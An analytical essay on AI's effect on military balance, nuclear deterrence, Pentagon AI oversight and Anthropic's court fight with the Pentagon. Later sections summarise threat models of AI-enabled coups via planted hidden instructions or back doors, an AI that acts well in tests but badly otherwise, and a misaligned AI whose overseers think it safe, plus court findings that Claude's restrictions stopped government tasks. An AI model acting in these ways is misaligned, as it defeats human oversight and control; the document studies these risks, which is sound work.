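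Nobody knows how large the slow share is. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that the case for AI substantially advancing science was getting stronger every day, but that there were very few measurements of its effect. They contrast the head of Microsoft, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by getting good predictions out of flawed theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. Microsoft's goal matches the tenfold speed-up in the example, but it is not a measurement.

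Better figures exist for AI software. Sytsma uses an estimate that recent software progress has had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, and a forecast that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes that only a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a lasting gap between countries after rivals had imitated the leader. Weapons research would probably speed up less than AI software research, since software developers can test a change without building anything.

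How far AI speeds up a given kind of research depends partly on how easily researchers can check its answers. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but engineers have to test a submarine detector at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical. Even if AI proposed the right material tomorrow, engineers would still have to make it, build it into a sensor and test whether the sensor could pick out a submarine. Better simulations could reduce the number of trials they needed, so this slow part of the work may shrink over time.

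A state with a six-month lead in AI might lose it before its first new factory opened. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, finds that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

War speeds up production, but by much less than a factor of ten. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and by a factor of 2.8 a year afterwards. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite massive government funding.

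Drone production is easier to scale up because it depends less on specialised factories. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, including civilian ones. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 300 to 500 million. Even a billion a year would be hard to reach, and Aschenbrenner writes of billions. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so an industrial explosion could exceed them. But factories would have to make the first few waves of robots in the ordinary way before robots could speed up production.

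China builds factories faster than Western countries do, which weakens the assumption that the country with the best AI will also have the most weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could become the dominant industrial power even if another country develops AGI first.

Training and organisation add further delays, as the slow spread of radio through the US Navy showed. In Fearon's example, an AI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but people still have to make thousands of small decisions about how to produce the drones and thousands more about how military units will use them. Many of these decisions involve conflicts between people who want different things and know things others do not. AI can give good advice about whose budget to cut, but the people concerned may still refuse.

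A short lead would therefore be most useful for attacks that need only software and existing equipment, most obviously cyberattacks. The most dangerous target would be an enemy's nuclear forces.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state that fell behind?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to devastate the attacker in return. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say this second-strike capability played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that if AI undermined this capability, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries.

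Nuclear weapons protect weak states because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a population 7 percent the size of the United States' and a tiny economy, yet Fearon judges it quite secure against invasion. To remove this protection from a rival, the leader in AI would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they fired, or stop almost everything they launched.

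Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do both. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the attacker would only have to destroy enough weapons that it could accept the damage from the rest.

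Fearon answers that thousands of steps would have to go right at the same time, with no chance to rehearse them. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so at least one launcher survives about 63 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

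This reassurance does not hold if one failure can disable every launcher. Suppose a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders has a 99 percent chance of working. Each launcher again has a 99 percent chance of being disabled, but they all fail together, so the chance that any of them can fire is only 1 percent. Buying more launchers would not help. With 200 of them, the chance that at least one survives rises to 87 percent if they fail independently, but stays at 1 percent under the cyberattack.

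The attacker would still have to know that its chance of success was 99 percent. It could not test the attack on the real system without risking discovery, and one mistake in the attack's code could leave the enemy's whole force intact.

#### Submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest launchers to find. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, answers Aschenbrenner by describing them as small metal tubes scattered hundreds of feet deep across a vast ocean. The attacker would need to find them all at about the same time and track them until its weapons arrived. Missing even one could be disastrous, since a single American submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move them into large lakes. Andrew Lim suggested Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai to Fearon, because enemy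 submarine hunters could not reach the submarines there.

On land, mobile missiles can use decoys and the other tricks that help small forces hide on a battlefield. Fearon adds that crews could decide at random where to drive, because no AI can predict a choice made by flipping a coin in private.

The best reason to doubt Fearon is that some of these defences take a decade or more to build. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a state with such long timetables might fail to stay ahead of an adversary whose science had sped up. But the attacker would face delays too, since it would have to build sensors and spread them across an ocean. The defender also has some much quicker responses, such as keeping bombers in the air, dispersing its mobile launchers and putting out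 more decoys while it works on better submarines.

#### Attacks on command systems

A cyberattack on command systems would avoid most of the delays an attacker would otherwise face. If it stopped a president's order to retaliate from reaching submarine crews, the attacker would not need to find the submarines first. A cyberattack is therefore the most plausible way for a short lead in AI to threaten second-strike capability.

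This threat may also be one of the cheapest to reduce. Militaries already keep nuclear systems largely separate from outside networks, and Fearon thinks they could separate them much more rigorously. They could protect messages that have to travel by radio with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes known only to the sender and receiver. LawAI adds that missiles can work with technology that engineers knew in the 1950s, which would leave AI with less software to exploit. Fearon also expects any loss of communications to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact.

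A weaker state might instead arrange to retaliate without waiting for an order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that automation might appeal to states that are losing ground. An attacker would then gain less by cutting off communications, but a false alarm or software fault could start a nuclear war.

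#### Missile defence

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike much more tempting. In the example with 100 independent launchers, suppose each survivor fires one warhead and the defence stops 90 percent of them. The chance that at least one warhead gets through falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. If each survivor fires four warheads, the chance is about 29 percent. Both are still large risks of losing a city, and the attacker would be relying on estimates it could never have tested in a real war.

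A defence would do worse against an arsenal that the attacker had not already reduced. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. If a defence did equally well against 300 nuclear warheads, three would get through.

The rival could also avoid the defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. These alternatives would preserve deterrence but make nuclear weapons harder to control.

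Fearon has no answer to the argument that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone can always imagine a new capability that defeats the latest defence. Nobody can rule out such a surprise, but a government cannot usefully prepare for a weapon that nobody can describe. The methods that proponents have described are less convincing once one counts the sensors, interceptors and drones they require.

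### What could a military lead achieve?

A state with better conventional forces might still be unable to make a nuclear rival give in. Fearon says nuclear weapons turn conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, into auctions, which are won by the side willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war. That may be the weaker side if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's ruler, for example, would care just as much about staying in power if his rival had better drones.

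The leading state would have more freedom against countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear rival did not consider vital. Fearon accepts that an army able to disable its opponent's communications and protect its own might gain a great deal, at least for a while. A lead in AI could therefore have serious military consequences without being decisive against every rival.

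Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that AI would make even conventional victories easy. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. In 1940 Germany misled France and Britain about where its main attack would come, and conquered France. If the Allied generals had noticed sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. AI might have identified this plan as Germany's best gamble, but the plan could still have failed.

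Speed would not guarantee victory either. A weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, as drones have in Ukraine, so an army using AI would have to keep replacing the weapons it lost. But Weisiger's argument is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal. The 1991 coalition did not need a gamble like Germany's to defeat Iraq, and a state that was 20 years ahead might not need one either.

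A state can win battles without getting the political result it wants. Weisiger argues that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it preferred. He doubts that AI propaganda would have solved the problem, because people who thought a message came from the enemy's AI might resist more strongly, even if the message was true.

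Robots could change this more than propaganda could. Aschenbrenner imagines dictators using millions of robots to police their own populations. If such robots could also control an occupied country, the occupier would need far fewer soldiers and local allies, and Weisiger's examples would become less relevant. This is still speculation, because no such robots exist, and the occupier would need to manufacture them in enormous numbers.

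### The danger of a mistaken belief

A government could go to war because it wrongly believes a rival is gaining a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for the risk of war than how close it actually is. A government that expected a rival to become unbeatable might sabotage the rival's AI project or attack the rival outright. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a state might risk nuclear escalation to prevent what it saw as a threat to its sovereignty.

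Overestimating the chance of being dominated could lead a government to start a war it should have avoided. Suppose it rates the harm of being dominated at 100, and the harm of a war that would certainly prevent it at 30. It prefers war if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If its advisers put the chance at 40 percent but the real chance is 5 percent, it starts a war that does six times the expected harm of waiting (30 rather than 5).

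Real governments would have other choices, and an attack might not stop the rival. Their decision would also depend on how suddenly they expected AI to improve. Pruet and colleagues explain that a lagging state has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it can respond as they appear. Attacking early becomes more attractive if the state expects an abrupt jump that would leave it defenceless.

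Governments are likely to misjudge the balance of power because they cannot count a rival's AI as they count its weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* therefore predicts that different states will reach different conclusions about it. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, in which case each side could think it was stronger.

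The leading state could make the opposite mistake and overestimate what its own AI can do. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, since few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Then even a modest improvement in finding missiles could be dangerous, because it would give both sides a reason to strike sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will take in putting AI into their nuclear systems. A government that thought it was falling behind might install software before testing it properly.

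Weisiger expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might not want to attack American AI projects. They might instead let the United States reach AGI first and concentrate on stealing the results, expecting to use them more effectively than the Americans.

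## Who can see into military AI today?

Governments hide military AI from their rivals, who may misjudge it as a result. They also hide much of it from the people who are supposed to hold them to account. In the United States, nobody outside the Pentagon can see all of its military AI. Citizens see announcements and leaks, Congress receives reports and briefings, auditors interview officials, and the company that trained a model may be unable to see what soldiers ask it.

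### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former government lawyer, calls this problem a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and the inner box is AI whose reasoning its users, and even its programmers, generally can't follow. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that it will be harder for anyone to check the executive branch, and that officials won't fully understand their own decisions.

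Outsiders can still learn about a decision when it is only hard to interpret or only secret. A bank's lending model may be hard to interpret, but a regulator can send it thousands of invented applications and see which ones it rejects. The public may never hear of a general's secret decision, but a committee with security clearances can ask the general to explain it. When the military uses AI inside a classified system, outsiders can't run tests like the regulator's, and the officer who answers the committee may not know why the software ranked one building above another.

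The outer box, national security secrecy, was already a problem before AI. Deeks describes congressional committees with few staff and limited expertise, and courts that largely defer to the executive on national security. She doesn't assume bad faith, since secrecy can make even honest officials careless and keeps out anyone who might challenge their shared assumptions.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of Deeks's book, explains how the inner box further hinders oversight. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also lack the will to investigate, since both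 parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

Allies can sometimes see more than legislators because they work alongside American forces and learn which tools those forces use. But an ally who receives a list of targets may not learn how American software ranked them. Allies can also refuse to cooperate. Journalists depend on sources, such as the people involved in the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike who described Maven's part in it. Those sources could describe what the software recommended, but perhaps not why it made those recommendations.

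An AI model's opacity may be easier to overcome than military secrecy. Software can record every question and answer, and investigators can ask the model the same question again, which they can't do with an officer's judgement. Someone with the records and access to the model could learn a lot about how it behaves without being able to explain its reasoning. But the military would have to keep the records and let that person read them, so secrecy is still the bigger obstacle.

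### What the law keeps out of public view

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. To see it, a person needs a clearance and a work-related reason. Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but military AI often involves classified information and companies' trade secrets, which agencies may withhold under separate exemptions.

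Most civilian federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. In an early round, 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 uses in total, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt. The inventory rules also leave out national security systems at other agencies. These include systems for intelligence work, systems for military command, and equipment that forms part of a weapon.

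A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to make yearly inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety. When Patel wrote in July 2025, the memorandum had no provision for publishing these inventories, so the public would not see them even if every agency complied.

The executive branch publishes some of its own rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel objects that the directive doesn't explain what is appropriate or specify who decides. Deeks wrote in her 2025 book that only the executive had so far imposed substantive rules on its use of national security AI.

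European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company supplies them. The main legal reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act does cover any civilian use of a military system. A company that sells a general model to European consumers must meet the Act's requirements for that model, but the Act does not show the public how an army uses a military version. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence.

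### What each audience can see

The table shows roughly what each American audience can see.

| Audience | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens and journalists | Budgets, announcements, court filings and leaks | Classified uses, test results and a list of the Pentagon's AI uses |
| Congress | Required reports and closed briefings | Incidents nobody reports, and how much AI contributed to a decision |
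| Auditors | Internal documents and interviews with officials | Anything the department doesn't keep track of |
| Courts | What the two sides in a lawsuit submit | Anything nobody sues over |
| Contractors | The systems they build and maintain | Uses beyond their contracts and clearances |
| The model's maker | Its own training and tests, and feedback from the military | Prompts and operations on classified systems |

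The last row may be the most surprising. Much of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's two court cases against the Pentagon, one of which Judge Rita Lin decided. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic delivers its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on the government version gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. On the civilian version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic therefore knows more about how the public uses Claude than about how the military does.

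This arrangement makes sense because militaries don't want suppliers reading their plans. But it separates the maker's knowledge of how the model was trained and where it tends to fail from the military's knowledge of what the model is being used for. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it for use, without the maker's supervision.

The Pentagon now uses AI to draft some of the reports it owes Congress, which rose in number from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). If every report took 200 hours, 1,400 of them would occupy about 140 full-time staff for a year, so officials have good reason to want help. But some of those hours presumably went to reading the records and arguing over what they meant. A draft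 that omits an awkward fact can read as well as one that includes it, and legislators can't tell from a report's text how carefully anyone checked it.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO has the legal power to ask for documents and interviews that journalists can't get. On 14 October 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a 24-page report on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. Officials told the auditors that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

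The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six broad priorities for applying them in 2021. A 2022 plan turned these into 64 tasks and divided them among offices. One of the first tasks completed required each part of the department to name someone to lead the work. In January 2026, a new strategy expanded the department's definition of "responsible AI" to include using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

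As of February 2026, the central office for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit, adds that during this gap four parts of the department had problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its tasks from the 2022 plan. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter setting out who does what.

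GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said no requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI priorities, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Ten selected cases out of 378 can't show how common these problems are. They also don't show that any system was unsafe, since an engineer may test a system well without using the official terms.

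GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

The department has also weakened its independent testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests of weapons to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. He said the change would make the armed forces more efficient and save a projected $300 million a year. Staffing has since partly recovered, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO warned that if the shortage lasts, the office will struggle to check whether weapons work as they should.

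The audit shows that government insight into military AI is valuable but can come slowly. Auditors found a lapse that the department had not publicized, but they published the finding almost two years after the council stopped meeting. They also had to rely on the Pentagon's AI office, which has the competing duties of speeding up the use of AI and making sure people use it responsibly. Since August 2025, that office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Michael, who holds the under secretary post, also led the talks with Anthropic.

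### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than those for civilian customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the strike.

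For about two years the Pentagon recorded no security concern about these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but not those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

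The Pentagon argued that the armed forces answer to elected leaders and the law, and that no supplier should have a veto over how they fight. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander might not have time for that during an operation. The Pentagon's worries grew when an Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

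Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Officials might, for instance, lawfully collect many separate records that only AI could combine into a detailed picture of one person's life. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. He also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

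On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

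Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Justice Department lawyers later interpreted the ban more narrowly, saying contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

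Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who described Anthropic as hostile. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws. Everyone accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so neither case was about whether it had to buy Claude.

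In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. On 25 September, it upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

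| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law in question? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, as the first row shows. The law Lin applied is aimed at covert sabotage, so she held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly asking questions and insisting on terms. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority found that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and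 that the Pentagon could not be sure it would work as needed.

The judges also interpreted the facts differently. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the civilian version of Claude. Lin saw this as a technical problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. She also pointed out that agencies had kept working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which she found hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

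The inner black box became part of the legal argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't reach a model already in use, government lawyers argued that it might secretly tamper with the next version instead. The worry has some basis, since a model could behave well in tests and badly under conditions nobody had tested. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. That left the question of whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials can more easily justify excluding a company on grounds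 of trust when its model is hard to inspect.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

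### What the public learned from the dispute

Journalists had been reporting both sides' positions since January, mostly from unnamed sources. The lawsuits added emails, internal memos and sworn statements. The public learned from these documents what Anthropic had allowed the military to do with Claude, how little the company could see afterwards, and who tests a model before the military uses it. The technical evidence came from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut it and relied on part of it.

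The California case also exposed a failure of congressional oversight. Before using its power to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon has to tell certain committees which less drastic measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices in which he said no such measures were available, without discussing any. Congress did not ask for more. To outsiders, the Pentagon appeared to have informed Congress as the law requires, and the public learned what was missing from the notices only because Anthropic sued. Anthropic didn't receive the full determination until 19 March, ten days after it filed its lawsuits, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

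The lawsuits revealed much less about how the military uses AI. Lin's ruling does not name the operation the executive asked about or describe what Claude did in it. Michael's account does not make clear whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else.

This kind of disclosure is also rare, because it requires a supplier to sue one of its most powerful customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A company that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to sue, so its contract is unlikely to come before a judge.

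The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight other companies, reached while both cases were pending, allow "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. This wording is close to the term Anthropic refused, but it doesn't show whether any of the companies negotiated limits. OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal in February, reportedly with a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this in a leaked memo as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, and outsiders would need to see the contract and the safeguards to know whether he was right.

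## Should the public have insight, or only officials?

A congressional committee with security clearances could read OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and test the company's "safety layer" without publishing anything, but the public would then have to take the committee's word for what it found. Supporters of public insight think this is not enough, for four reasons. Supporters of secrecy reply that cleared officials can do most of what the public could, while giving less away to the enemy.

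The two sides disagree about whether the public should have information such as what the newest models can do, how often they fail and who decides how to use them. Few people on either side want to publish target lists or model weights, or to hide the fact that militaries use AI.

### Errors, consent and fear of rivals

Mistakes are usually easier to find when more people look. Suppose a developer's safety claim contains a flaw that each competent reviewer has a 2 percent chance of noticing. Thirty reviewers working independently would have about a 45 percent chance of finding it, and 300 would almost certainly find it. The same applies to claims about effectiveness, such as Maven's fiftyfold gain in targeting speed. But public scrutiny helps only if outsiders have enough information to judge the claim, which a press release may not provide, if they don't all share one blind spot, and if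 somebody acts on what they find.

Secrecy can also hide errors from the people inside a project. In the Manhattan Project, the army tried to give each worker only the information that worker needed. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this had kept scientists from realising they could make enough uranium-235 for an atomic bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, as quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Szilard was among the policy's harshest critics, and his figure is a guess. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, got the army to relax the rule there. He held regular meetings where division leaders shared their problems, according to Shapin (2021) in *Loose Talk*. The public learned nothing from these meetings, so the example supports letting more people review a project, but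 not necessarily the public.

The argument from consent is that citizens can't approve or reject what they don't know exists. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953 that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy". In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein complains that secrecy has made Americans feel that nuclear policy is dangerous to discuss, even when no technical secrets are involved, as with the question of whether the president alone should be able to order a launch.

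This argument holds only if consent requires knowledge of the programme itself. Democracies have always kept some secrets, and voters can approve of having an intelligence service without knowing its agents' names. But they need to know in general terms what they are approving. Voters who have never heard that software ranks targets can't tell their legislators whether to allow it.

Secrecy may also exaggerate fears about rivals, because outsiders can't challenge an estimate when they can't see the evidence for it. In early 1944, Allied intelligence suggested that Germany might be well on its way to an atomic bomb. But the historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Germany had essentially decided not to build one, and that its project probably employed about 1,000 people. Governments also underestimate rivals.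 The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, shocked American intelligence, according to the historian Houghton.

This is the weakest of the four arguments, because it assumes that outsiders would judge a rival better than officials do. In 1944 the missing facts were in Germany, so publishing American files would not have revealed them.

### Armed forces that cannot refuse orders

The remaining argument is that a small group with secret AI could seize or abuse power. Today such a group would still need soldiers, who may refuse to obey, as those in Petrograd did in 1917. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI, identifies two such checks on governments. If a government does too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, they may revolt or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would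 weaken both checks, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they had any effect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator whose army and police consist of completely loyal drones and robots. It also discusses how someone might seize such a force from its lawful commanders. An insider could plant hidden instructions, a hacker could use a back door, or a leader already in office could turn the machines on the country's other institutions (a self-coup).

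AI companies could become a danger before anyone automates an army. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks when a developer uses a powerful model internally without releasing it. The company might gain abilities in intelligence analysis and cyberattack that only states have had, without the checks that democracies place on states. A government might gradually come to depend on that company. Someone might also plot a coup, which would take far fewer people with advanced AI.

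A plot that involves fewer people has fewer who might reveal it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others, a plot involving 200 people has about a 13 percent chance of staying secret, while one involving ten has about a 90 percent chance.

These are forecasts, since nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup and every army still depends on people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites work showing that rulers make ordinary coups harder by dividing armed force among several organisations. A similar defence for military AI might be to let several separate offices shut a system down or take it back, but this would work only if no single group could block all of them. The paper also cites evidence that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups. Such a leader could use secret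 AI for surveillance long before robot soldiers existed.

Public insight helps here only if voters and legislators learn of the danger while they can still act on it, for example by insisting that control of a robot army be divided. This is the hardest of the four arguments for supporters of secrecy to answer, because the officials with clearances may belong to the group that is abusing its power. Giving clearances to judges and opposition legislators would partly address this problem, but only if the executive tells them the truth.

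### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the arguments about error and power in the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to automate their own research. He thought their leaders would fear a public backlash, tougher competition and enemies who might try to shut them down. Secrets would also be easier to keep because automated research would need fewer staff.

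A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo lists some of the questions they would face. Should the AI obey its owners even if they become corrupt? Whose side should it take if the company and the government disagree? Should the company retrain it so people can monitor its reasoning, even if that takes time and makes it less capable? He thinks the most likely outcome is that the AI is misaligned, meaning it lacks the goals people wanted it to have, while the group in charge believes it is fine. If the AI did work as intended, the group would have unprecedented power and might misuse it out of fear, for example to avoid trial for its earlier reckless decisions.

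He expects the White House to join in the secrecy. If a company hid its AGI from the president, a single employee could expose it, and the government might shut the project down. If the company instead told the president that it had a dangerous technology and needed help keeping it from China, the president would see that employee as a traitor. The White House could then help prevent leaks and discredit leakers. It would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might talk, so the president would have little way to check the company's assurances.

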